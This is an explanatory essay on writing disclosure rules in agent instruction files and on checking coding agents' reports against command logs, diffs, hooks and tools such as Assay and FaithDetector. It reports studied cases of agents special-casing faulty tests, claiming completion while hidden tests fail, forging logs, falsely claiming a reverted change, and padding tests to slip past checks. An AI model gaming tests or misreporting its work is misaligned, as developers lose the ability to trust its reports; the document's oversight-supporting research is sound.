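The descriptive version is the weakest because an agent could treat it as background information. The conditional version covers a case that the prescriptive one doesn't, so a project may want both.

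By October 2026, the most common form of instruction was a plain command such as "Run the tests", without words like "must" or "always". Most instruction sets (80.9%) mark at least one rule as mandatory. Just over half tie a directive to a specific point in the work (54.7%), and a similar share include an exception to a directive (53.7%). Only 8.6% name a particular agent, which fits the idea of one file for all agents.

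Zarzycki also found that 74.0% of directives give no reason. Most instruction sets (82.9%) explain at least one directive, but only 10.8% cite an incident or other evidence. Many rules, such as a preference for single quotes, don't need an explanation, and every extra sentence takes up space in each session.

Reporting rules benefit from a reason more than most rules do, because agents have to apply them to situations the author didn't foresee. Suppose the shop writes "List any migration step you skipped, because the person on call runs those steps by hand before the release." An agent that tested a migration on only half of the orders hasn't exactly skipped the step, but the reason makes it clear that the person on call needs to know about the other half. Zarzycki notes that it is an open question whether agents apply rules better when the rules include reasons.

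Stating the reason for a rule also helps the people who maintain the file. If the shop later automates its migrations, a developer who reads "because the person on call runs those steps by hand" can see that the rule is out of date. Without the reason, they would have to find whoever wrote the rule, or leave it in.

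## Whether agents follow the rules

Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md requires an agent to run `npm test` and report how many tests failed. The agent can break this rule by not running the tests, by leaving out the result, or by reporting a wrong result. The command log shows whether the agent ran the tests, and the final report shows whether it included a result. Checking whether that result is correct requires comparing the two. An agent can be good at running tests but bad at reporting the results accurately, so a single compliance rate for a reporting rule wouldn't mean much.

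A researcher could test a reporting rule directly by giving agents the same tasks with two versions of an instruction file, identical except for that rule, and comparing their reports with the records. Each task would need to include a problem to disclose, such as the expired password that kept the shop's agent from testing its migration. If agents disclosed the problem in 50% of reports without the rule and 70% with it, the researcher would need roughly 90 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

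The experiments below test either other kinds of rules in instruction files or reporting instructions in prompts, so they are indirect evidence of whether agents follow reporting rules in instruction files. Lulla and Zhang's experiment on disclosing new libraries would be a more direct test, but so far it is only a protocol.

### Does the agent run the check?

Agents seem fairly good at running commands that an instruction file names. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of model and harness on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent did the tasks with the developers' file, with a file generated by its own `/init`-style command, and with no file. They also tested the agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real GitHub issues, with and without generated files.

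All the models ran more tests when they had an instruction file. They also used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that difference is probably because files are more likely to mention `uv` in projects that use it. The increase in testing is better evidence that agents follow the file, because they did the same tasks with and without one.

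The extra work had little effect on how many tasks they solved:

| Tasks and file | Average change in success rate | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 138 tasks, developers' file | +2.4% | Up to +19% |
| 138 tasks, generated file | −2% | +23% on average |
| 300 tasks, generated file | −0.5% | +20% on average |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. This is a reason to keep unnecessary instructions out of the file, but a weak argument against verification rules. If an agent runs the tests, sees a failure it can't fix and says so, the rule has worked even though the task is unsolved. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't measure what the agents reported.

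On small tasks, a verification rule may improve nothing because some agents already run the tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Sandeep Dhuri gave the four agents a 278-word rules file, no file, or a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Claude Code and Codex CLI always ran the tests before their final message, even in the 96 steps without a file. The rules file didn't tell them to run tests. A project that added such a rule and then saw perfect compliance could easily credit the rule for something the agent already did.

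In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate following a rule from behaving that way by default. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across places such as the system prompt, project files and the user's messages. To label which rules went against the models' defaults, they ran tasks without particular rules and filled in the remaining labels by judgement. The models followed 72.1–85.9% of the rules that applied, but only 66.1–78.6% of those that went against their defaults, with each model's rate falling by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

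Running a short test suite is probably close to a coding agent's default, while writing "none" under every empty heading probably isn't, especially if the harness asks for brevity. An average over all rules is therefore likely to flatter a disclosure rule. (Another language model helped to judge 86.8% of the verdicts, so small differences between models shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

Results are also less reassuring for larger projects with many rules. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 rules that a program could check. They tested four models, each in two harnesses, on 500 tasks that ran from fixing a bug to writing the pull request. The agents violated 43.1% of the rules that applied. In the runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of the violations, such as committing without first running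 the test suite, could be seen only in the record of the agent's actions.

The programs make this study easy to repeat, but they check the rules imperfectly. About 64% of the checks only approximate the rule they represent, and two reviewers who examined 150 of them accepted 87.2%.

### Does the agent make the disclosure?

Dang and colleagues gave agents the rules in two ways. In one setting, the prompt supplied links to the project's documentation and told the agent to look there first. In the other, it told the agent to read a local Markdown file that listed the rules. These are the shares of applicable rules that the agents followed, with ranges covering the two harnesses:

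| Subject of the rules | Links to documentation | Local file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language and framework style | 84% | 85–86% |
| Tests and test style | 67–71% | 71–75% |
| Git and commit conventions | 60–63% | 87–90% |
| Pull request and release information | 36–40% | 52–59% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 15–21% | 27–31% |

Putting the rules in a local file helped. When given only links, agents tried to fetch the documentation in 28.9% of runs and got any of its text in 12.6%. When given a local file, they opened it in 91.6% of runs. With the local file, compliance with commit conventions rose to nearly 90%, but compliance with rules on AI contributions stayed below a third.

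One of those rules is Django's requirement to disclose which AI tools helped with a contribution and what each was used for. Not all 37 rules in the category are about disclosure, so 27–31% isn't exactly a disclosure rate. But Dang and colleagues report that agents often left out required disclosures even when they had the rules. The models were mostly smaller, cheaper ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and stronger models might do better.

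An AGENTS.md that the harness loads automatically should work at least as well as a file the agent has to open, so the gain in the right-hand column is encouraging. The gap between the rows matters more for reporting rules, because a high score on commit conventions doesn't mean that an agent will make a required disclosure. But an agent that omits its model's name might well still report that the tests failed.

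Asking agents for a report can make them much more likely to disclose a workaround. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which no correct solution can pass the visible tests. In 55 runs, the agent passed anyway by adding a special case to its code for the faulty test. While working, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not mention the special case in any of their 52 runs of this kind, and Haiku 5.5 mentioned it in two of its three. Ghosh then asked each agent for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports described the special case.

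This shows that the agents could describe an awkward fact accurately when given a chance, and that a broad request was enough to get them to do it. It doesn't show that they had been hiding the fact, because Sonnet and Opus wrote almost nothing while they worked, and the harness ended each session as soon as the tests passed, before the agent could write a report.

An instruction file might not work as well as Ghosh's request, which came immediately before the report, because the agent may have read the file hours earlier. A developer can get the same timing by asking for the disclosure again at the end, but this loses much of the convenience of a standing rule.

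### Which disclosure instructions work

Ghosh also ran a small pilot that comes closest to directly testing a reporting rule, although the instruction was in a prompt rather than a project file. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to repair programs whose tests contradicted each other. One prompt prohibited editing the tests and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so." In all 12 runs with that prompt, the model reported that the work was not done. Without the added sentence, it did so in eight of 12 runs. In the other four, it said "done" but explained the problem.

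The comparison doesn't isolate the sentence's effect, because half of the runs without it also included a warning that reporting failure would block a release. Even ignoring that, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The sentence may have stopped the model from calling failed work done, but the model didn't hide the failure under any of the prompts, so there were no dishonest reports to correct.

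General appeals to honesty seem less dependable. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Huang and others (not the group behind *Harness-IF*) that used eight scenarios in which agents tend to leave a serious flaw out of an otherwise successful report. Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response." increased disclosure in most scenarios. But in one where a tool call had not returned all its data, GPT-5.5 mentioned the missing data in 0 of 200 reports without the sentence and 0 of 200 with it.

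Yet the same model identified the missing data every time when asked directly whether any tool call had left some out. A general request for honesty hadn't led it to report the gap, even though it could recognise it. For the shop, "List every command that failed or returned incomplete output" therefore looks like a better rule than "Be honest about your work". This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that asking for an ordinary summary recovered almost none of the missing facts. A direct question is still easier to answer than a standing rule is to follow, because it specifies exactly where to look and involves no other task.

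Rocchia's own experiment tested a structured record alongside the agent's prose. One section of the record either listed open items or declared that none remained, similar to the "none" line in the shop's reporting rules. As the title says, the record mirrored the prose. This suggests that a required field won't necessarily make an agent report a problem it would otherwise omit. The format comes from a tool Rocchia wrote, so the unflattering result is more believable.

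An instruction file without a reporting rule seems to improve reports only slightly. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri gave each final message up to three points for its evidence trail, one each for saying what the agent was authorised to do, what it did and what it checked. The average was 1.76 without a file, 1.86 with a neutral file and 1.89 with the rules file, so the coding rules themselves added at most a few hundredths of a point. Those rules covered secure passwords and exact arithmetic but not reporting, so the scores are weak evidence of what a disclosure rule would achieve.

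### Is the disclosure true?

In the same study, some reports described the tests accurately but wrongly claimed that the work was complete. The agents worked on small web applications in three steps, and hidden tests checked each step. With the rules file, Codex CLI passed 67.7% of the hidden tests after the final step, compared with 99.0% without a file and 100% with the neutral file. The other three agents' pass rates differed by less than 2.5 percentage points between the rules file and no file.

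The trouble came from a rule meant to stop repeated requests from taking effect twice. If a customer's browser resends a payment request after a lost connection, for example, the customer shouldn't pay twice. Servers often prevent this by requiring an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same when the sender repeats a request. The file required such a key for "any handler that can be retried" and gave payments and automatic notifications from other services as examples. It also required the strictest reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement, but another line limited the agent to implementing exactly what the task specified.

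Codex CLI followed the strict reading and required a label in places the task hadn't mentioned, such as when issuing access keys. Its own tests sent the label and passed, but the hidden tests didn't send one, so the application rejected many of their requests. In 11 of the 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

These are 11 of the study's 13 overclaims, but the agent's own record didn't contradict them. All 11 came from four repositories, where later steps carried over the first step's mistake. In each repository, the agent wrote in its first report that the application required a key. The agent had a defensible reason for its choice, since the file's instructions conflicted.

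The shop could require the agent to list "any requirement you added because of this file, and the line that required it". A developer who reads "I now require an idempotency key because AGENTS.md says so" can object immediately. Three of the 11 reports mentioned the repository's rules or instructions, but with the other eight, the developer had to work out where the requirement came from. A rule to run the tests or a general rule to be honest wouldn't have helped here.

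A user can also push an agent towards a false statement. Parikh tested how agents respond when a user insists on something that the repository's documentation contradicts. Codex CLI and Gemini 3.5 Flash each went along with the user in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code, Fable 5 and several others never went along without mentioning it. Six replies per agent is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to worry a team whose instruction file contains facts that its developers sometimes get wrong.

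The final reports in Ghosh's study disclosed every special case, whereas in Smyth and colleagues' OverclaimBench most reports on incomplete reviews misled the user, even though the prompt asked how the agent had scoped its work. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this gap. A special case is a single deliberate edit that the agent made a few minutes earlier. To report unread files accurately, an agent has to keep track of a hundred or more files and notice which ones it hasn't opened. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files and told the user it had read the full source. Disclosure rules are likely to work better for events, such as a failed command or a workaround, than for how much the agent has read, unless it also has a way to keep count.

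### Length, position and contradictions

Developers often worry that an important rule will get lost in a long file. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, using a rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. The rule has nothing to do with reporting, but compliance is easy to check, and the models never added the comment to any of the 1,669 functions they wrote without an instruction file.

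McMillan varied four features of the files. These are the shares of functions that followed the rule in the main experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions that followed the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three-quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% |
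| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two nested files | 67.7%, 68.2% and 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | No, yes | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of the features had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the data were evidence of no effect. For position and the number of files, the experiment could rule out only differences larger than about six points, so putting a reporting rule at the top might still help a little.

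The task affected compliance much more. Agents followed the rule in 84.4% of functions when building a button, 71.3% when building an analytics page and 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds of following the rule dropping by 5.6% for each additional function. At that rate, an agent that followed the rule 80% of the time on its first function would follow it about 63% of the time on its sixteenth, although the actual decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan found the decline only while exploring the data.

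The decline is still a bad sign for reporting rules. Compliance fell even though every `// @tracked` comment gave the model another example to copy, and a reporting rule doesn't get these repeated examples. On the other hand, finishing a task might be a better reminder of the rule than writing a tenth function in a row. McMillan's sessions were also fairly short, with a median of 14 turns, so they don't show what happens after a harness has summarised a long conversation.

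McMillan lengthened the file with ordinary project information, measured compliance with one rule, and detected no effect of length. The 500-line result suggests that a developer needn't delete the architecture notes to make room for a test rule. Adding twenty rules that all apply to the same final report is a different change, so the result doesn't show that an agent can fill in a report with twenty required headings as reliably as one with five.

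Huang and colleagues tested what happens when instructions from different places conflict, and found that system prompts, project files and user instructions generally prevailed over descriptions of tools and skills. The experiment covered only four conflicts, but it gives some support for putting an important reporting rule in AGENTS.md rather than in a skill's description.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

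Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that instruction files should tell agents what not to do. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on real bugs and changed only the contents of CLAUDE.md. They chose bugs that the agent had fixed in one or two of three attempts when it had no rules, so that differences would be visible.

One experiment tested an agent on 35 bugs, removing each of 18 rules in turn. The agent fixed fewer bugs when any of three rules was removed, all of them prohibitions (against refactoring unrelated code, adding dependencies and changing unrelated files). It fixed more when any of four others was removed, all of them positive instructions (to read the test files, follow the code style, handle edge cases and preserve compatibility). Removing any of the remaining 11 made little difference.

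The pattern is fragile. A rule counted as helpful or harmful if removing it changed the success rate by more than five percentage points, and with 35 bugs, a different result on just two was enough. With a threshold of ten points, the pattern is no longer statistically significant. Only the rule against unrelated refactoring had a significant effect by itself. Removing it lowered the success rate by 20 points, but Zhang and colleagues note that this effect would not be significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

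In another of their experiments, rules chosen at random helped as much as expert-written ones. Claude fixed 50.0% of 58 bugs with no rules and 63.8% with either set. Rules from the wrong domain, such as advice about a web interface for a Python task, also seemed to help. The researchers suggest that simply having rules makes the agent more careful.

A simpler explanation is that the agent had an unlucky run without rules. Every set of rules was compared with the same 50.0% baseline, so one low figure would make them all look good. In a separate experiment on the number of rules, Claude fixed 60.3% of the same 58 bugs without any rules. Against that figure, the random and expert-written files would each have led to only two more fixes. That experiment tested up to 50 rules and found no clear decline, which agrees with McMillan's result for length.

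These experiments also measured whether Claude fixed the bug, not whether it followed the rule. An instruction to follow the code style could lower the success rate because the agent obeyed it and put effort into style. A rule such as "list every skipped step" isn't meant to fix bugs, so the success rate is a poor measure of its value.

*Harness-IF* is more relevant here because it measured whether agents followed each rule. Huang and colleagues found that failures were concentrated among rules that demand action. If that applies to reporting rules, agents will break "Report how many tests failed" more often than "Do not write 'done' if the tests did not run." But an agent can obey the prohibition by writing "finished" or by not mentioning the tests. The shop needs the positive instruction to learn how many tests failed, and can add the prohibition to rule out the worst report.

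Written guidance can also fail because the agent lacks a suitable tool. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, found that adding guidelines alone made several kinds of misbehaviour worse. The researchers think this happened because the guidelines called for careful, narrow edits while the agent had only general tools for changing files. Tools with built-in limits worked better, such as one that could edit only a named function and so couldn't overwrite the rest of the file. For a reporting rule, the equivalent might be a test command that prints the number of skipped tests, so that the agent can copy it into its report instead of searching for it.

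### Why the files keep growing

Even if agents can handle long files, people have to maintain them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Outside major rewrites, each commit added an average of 4.7 more instructions than it removed.

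Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule and then don't dare to delete it. Suppose two lines in the shop's AGENTS.md each get the agent to report failing tests. Deleting either line alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but deleting both brings the old problem back. Unless a developer remembers why each rule is there, they would have to test every combination to be certain which rules are safe to remove. A file with *n* rules has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, or about 550 billion for 39 rules.

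The histories fit this account. The chance that someone deletes a particular instruction halves roughly every three commits after it is added. Because the chance falls so quickly, Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted one at a time. At that rate, a project that adds four rules per commit would keep about three of them until somebody rewrites the file.

Most instruction removals happen in such rewrites, with 67.2% coming in commits that cut at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. The files then started growing again, faster than before. Reporting rules are particularly at risk because their loss is easy to miss. Dropping "list every skipped step" only makes the reports shorter, while dropping the build command may make the next agent fail at once, which somebody will notice.

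Older rules might also survive because they are better, with the bad ones already deleted. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and found that it fit the data poorly, but histories alone can't establish the cause. A controlled experiment gives stronger support for the forgetting explanation. Language models maintained a prompt over 51 rounds, trying to satisfy requirements they could infer only from failures. Some could attach comments recording why they had added each instruction, which later maintainers saw but the model doing the task did not. Prompts with these comments ended 1.4% larger than a reference set of instructions, while prompts without comments ended 211.3% larger. Both kinds satisfied 44.0% of the requirements, so the extra instructions did not help.

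Limiting the size of AGENTS.md does not necessarily limit a project's rules as a whole. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a project whose file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. The developer added an automatic limit, and by day 41 the file had shrunk to 1,435 words, but much of the text had moved into skills and nested files. In total, the project's rules grew from 4,921 words at the start to 15,122 at the end, even after the developer had cut them by a third by hand. An agent may miss reporting rules that have been moved this way, because a skill or nested file may not be loaded when the agent writes its report.

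Recording the reason for a rule is cheap by comparison, yet Chakrabarti found a recorded reason for only 0.9% of instructions. In CLAUDE.md, the shop could put the history in an HTML comment, which Claude Code removes before the model sees the file:

```md
<!-- Added in June after a report said "done" although nobody had run
     the undo script. Delete this rule when the release runs it
     automatically. -->
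List every migration step you skipped, because the person on call
runs those steps by hand before the release.
```

The comment tells the next maintainer when the rule can go, while the reason after "because" stays where the agent can use it.

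## Checking the report against the record

A project doesn't have to take an agent's word for everything in its report. The harness logs the agent's commands, test programs return exit codes, and Git can show what changed. These are the records that could confirm each line of the shop's original six-line block:

| Line of the block | Record to check | What still needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
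| 1. Run `npm test` before saying the task is done | Command log | Nothing, if the log is complete |
| 2. Give the numbers passed and failed | Exit code and test output | Whether the tests check the right behaviour |
| 3. List skipped steps, and why | A written checklist, compared with the log | Steps that nobody wrote down |
| 4. List unconfirmed assumptions | None | Nearly everything |
| 5. Name files changed outside the task | Diff | Which changes the task needed |
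| 6. Write "none" where a list is empty | The record for that list | The same as for that list |

No record lists an agent's assumptions. A diff might show that discount codes expire at midnight in the shop's time zone, but not that the agent chose that time zone without asking whether to use the customer's. The conversation can show that a reported assumption wasn't one, for example because the developer did specify a time zone, but it can't show that the report includes every assumption. Risks and most explanations of what caused a bug can't be fully checked against the record either.

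Test output that the agent types into its report isn't a record either, because the agent may have made it up. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 projects, including Claude Code. In 53 of them, the agent forged evidence such as terminal logs. There were also 86 labels for unsupported claims of having done something and 50 for overconfidence in flawed or unchecked work. The paper counts these as 189 incidents, but one incident can have several labels, so the true number may be lower. The issues are user complaints, so they also can't show how often this happens.

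One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to modify any existing code. The model changed a configuration file, then said it had reverted the change and reported a clean diff, although the modifications were still there. The developer could have caught this by running `git diff`. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that tools tie an agent's claims to command traces, diffs and checks of the environment, and stop the agent safely if verification fails. They didn't test this design, but projects can already build parts of it.

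### Running the tests when the agent tries to finish

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed moment. In *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow* (2026), van der Lee calls the instructions in AGENTS.md "suggestions" and recommends a hook or another automatic check for any rule that must always hold. CLAUDE.md is likewise only context for the model. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, hooks give developers "deterministic control" because they don't depend on the model choosing to run them.

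Claude Code and Codex both have a `Stop` event that suits a test rule. When the agent finishes its response, the harness runs the project's script. If the script prints nothing, the turn ends. If it prints a decision to block and a reason, the harness passes the reason to the model, which continues working. In Codex, the reason becomes a new user prompt, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. The shop could use a script like this in either harness:

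```bash
#!/bin/bash
INPUT=$(cat)
if LOG=$(npm test 2>&1); then exit 0; fi

if [ "$(echo "$INPUT" | jq -r '.stop_hook_active')" = "true" ]; then
  # Second attempt: let the agent stop, but warn the developer
  echo '{"systemMessage": "npm test still fails"}'
else
  # First attempt: send the agent back with the end of the output
  echo "$LOG" | tail -n 40 |
    jq -Rs '{decision: "block", reason: ("Fix or report:\n" + .)}'
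fi
```

The first time the tests fail, the script stops the agent from finishing and shows it the last 40 lines of output. If the tests still fail when the agent next tries to finish, the script lets it stop and warns the developer, whatever the agent reported. If the script blocked every time, an agent that couldn't fix a failure might keep trying or weaken the test. Claude Code overrides the hook only after eight consecutive blocks with no tool call in between, so an agent that kept editing could go on for much longer.

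If `npm test` itself is the hook instead of the script, Claude Code will probably let the agent finish with failing tests. Test programs usually return exit code 1 on failure, but on most events Claude Code blocks only on exit code 2 or an explicit decision. Developers can change this with an `onFailure` setting.

A "deterministic" hook may still not run or finish. `Stop` hooks don't run if the user interrupts the agent, and a developer can turn hooks off. Codex skips a project's hooks until the developer has reviewed and trusted them, and again if their definition changes. A colleague who has just cloned the shop's repository may therefore have no test check, although Codex prints a warning at startup. Both harnesses stop waiting for a command hook after ten minutes by default, so a test suite that takes longer needs a higher limit.

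`Stop` hooks also run after every response. Even if a developer only asks what `isPast` does, the script above runs the whole test suite before the turn ends. The shop could have the script check for code changes first.

Claude Code can also use a model to make the decision. One of Anthropic's examples starts a subagent that runs the test suite and checks the results, but this feature is experimental, and Anthropic recommends ordinary commands for production work. A model adds little here because the exit code already shows whether the tests passed. A model might be more useful for the shop's migration checklist, which requires judging whether the agent's commands count as testing the undo script. According to OpenAI, Codex skips model-based hooks.

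### What a command log can miss

Developers can also use hooks to log commands, but which commands appear in the log depends on the event that triggers the hook. One of Anthropic's samples records each command before it runs, even if another hook then blocks it, so `npm test` can appear in the log without having run. Another sample records commands only after they succeed, so the log omits failed test runs, which a reviewer would want to see.

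A log used to check an agent's reports should include the exit code and output of both successful and failed commands. Codex's event for completed tools also covers failed shell commands, but OpenAI warns that it doesn't yet catch every shell call. The complete session file is usually a better source than a homemade log. Even that file won't show what happened outside the session, such as a test the developer ran by hand or a server that restarted after the session ended.

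### Repeating the checks on another machine

Continuous integration runs a project's checks on a pushed commit, using a separate machine, so it tests the version that reviewers will merge. If the agent forgot to commit a file or relied on a package installed only on its own machine, the tests will probably fail. The result usually appears on the pull request, so reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's report of "215 passed".

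A full test run in continuous integration comes too late to correct the agent's first report, so a project might also run a short suite in a hook. The full run also won't reveal that the agent weakened tests in the same commit, or catch mistakes that the tests don't cover, such as the time-zone error that made codes expire at 7 p.m.

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that blocks merges without current evidence. When an agent claims that tests pass, the tool stores the command it ran, the exit code, a fingerprint of the output and the number of tests. It ties this record to a second fingerprint, of the code the claim covers and everything that code depends on. If the second fingerprint has changed, the claim is out of date and the tests have to run again.

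In the shop, `discounts/` uses code from `lib/`, so a change to `lib/dates.js` would invalidate an earlier test result for discounts, but a change to an unrelated folder would not. Tiwari and colleagues simulated random edits to four modules at a time in five public repositories. Their method required rechecking between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims, while a rule that any edit invalidates every claim would have required rechecking all of them. Checking only whether the module named in a claim had changed would have taken less work, but it missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed rechecking.

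Before a merge, Assay also requires evidence for code that depends on the change, and someone other than the claimant has to accept that evidence. In one scripted trial, a program broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the bug with a placeholder, and ran a real test command that passed. A careless reviewer accepted the result, but Assay blocked the merge because fewer tests had run than before. An agent could still get around this check by adding as many trivial tests as it deleted. Tiwari and colleagues suggest tracking individual tests to prevent this.

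Assay blocked all nine bad scenarios and allowed all three honest ones. This was a modest test, since the same people designed the scenarios and the checks, the project had only twelve files, and no AI model took part. Assay's designers say it can show only that evidence is plausible, not that it is sufficient.

### Letting Git list the changed files

An agent doesn't need to remember which files it changed, because Git can list them:

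```bash
git diff --name-status "$START"            # changed since the task began
git ls-files --others --exclude-standard   # new files not yet in Git
```

`$START` is the commit the agent began from. `git status` alone would miss files the agent had already committed. A hook that watches only the agent's editing tools would miss files the agent changed with shell commands. Anthropic recommends scanning the whole working folder in a `Stop` hook if a project needs to detect every change.

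The agent then only has to explain each file. For the discount fix with its unneeded shipping edit, the result might be:

| Change, from Git | Reason, from the agent |
| --- | --- |
| `discounts/expiry.js` modified | Codes now last until the end of their expiry date |
| `lib/dates.js` modified | New function `endOfDay`, which the fix calls |
| `shipping/dates.js` modified | |

A missing reason is easy to see, and a script can reject a pull request for it. The script can't check whether "small cleanup" is a good reason, though, and reviewers still need the diff to find unneeded edits within a listed file.

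The list leaves out files that Git ignores, such as those containing passwords, and anything outside the repository, including database changes. It may also include the developer's unfinished edits, unless each task starts from a clean copy of the repository.

### Using a model to check the claims

Many claims don't correspond to just one command or file. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check these claims, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the conversation and tool records from before the agent wrote it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and a reason. Yang and colleagues' taxonomy of reporting errors guides the comparison. FaithDetector doesn't see the user's later complaints, so it can't use them to find errors.

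A test of FaithDetector on 419 reports compared its results with human annotations. The baseline was the same model, with access to the same material, simply asked to find unfaithful claims. After exclusions such as unresolved claims and technical failures, the comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, against 80.42% for the baseline, a difference of 12.64 percentage points (95% interval 9.71 to 15.49).

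The 93% score is a macro-F1, the average of the detector's F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, not the share of its answers that were right. For unfaithful claims, its precision *P*, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90.93%, and its recall *R*, the share of unfaithful claims it found, was 86.98%. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which gives 88.91%. The F1 score for faithful claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, which matters because most claims were faithful. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 79% of these claims, but its macro-F1 would have been only 44%.

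The counts are easier to interpret. The published rates imply these:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |

If these rates held for a developer who reads twenty reports a day, FaithDetector would raise about two false alarms and miss about three unfaithful claims each day. That is accurate enough to help the developer decide what to inspect, but not to approve a deployment automatically. Yang and colleagues also present FaithDetector as support for a human reviewer.

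In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the page had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim and the baseline didn't. In another, the agent said that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The annotators accepted this claim because the file hadn't existed before and the command normally creates it. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

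The evaluation's annotators and detector may share mistakes, and excluding unresolved claims removes many cases where the record was incomplete. The sessions also came from public repositories, so results on a company's private code could differ. Having a leading model read a long session for every report takes time and costs money, so a team might reserve it for reports that someone will rely on when merging or deploying code.

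### Linking claims to evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that leaves the reader to judge whether the record supports an agent's claims. The tool collects Codex's session records through hooks and transcripts, and turns them into a graph that connects claims with actions, files and checks. A `supports` link goes from a piece of evidence to the claim it justifies, and a `checked_by` link goes from a change to the test that checked it. A reviewer can start from a claim such as "the new function works" and follow the links back to the original commands and output.

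In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a short route that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which run had checked the route and which had checked the safeguard.

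LEDGER takes its records directly from the session, but a model decides how to group and link them. Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete or wrong, so the tool also shows the original records. They present two case studies but no accuracy score. LEDGER therefore seems most useful for someone who already intends to investigate a report and wants to find the relevant commands faster.

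### What the written rule still contributes

Even with these checks, the instruction file has to tell the agent what counts as finished. Van der Lee recommends enforcing important rules automatically, but his sample AGENTS.md also tells the agent to run `npm test` before finishing any task. With that instruction, the agent can find a failure while it's working on the relevant code, rather than from a hook after it has written its report. Several agents can also use the same instruction file, whereas Claude Code and Codex keep their hook settings in different places.

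Disclosure rules also make skipped steps easier to catch. FaithDetector checks the claims in a report, so it can easily miss a skipped step that the report omits. If the agent must write "none" when it skipped nothing, FaithDetector has a claim to check. Checks can't supply the agent's reasons or assumptions, so the report has to include them.

The shop can remove the parts that scripts now handle, which leaves a shorter block:

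```md
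## Before you report a task as done
- Run `npm test` as you work. A hook runs it again when you finish.
- Run `scripts/changed-files.sh` and give a reason for each file.
- Name each required step you did not complete, and why.
  If there are none, write "none".
- List any assumption I might have decided differently.
```
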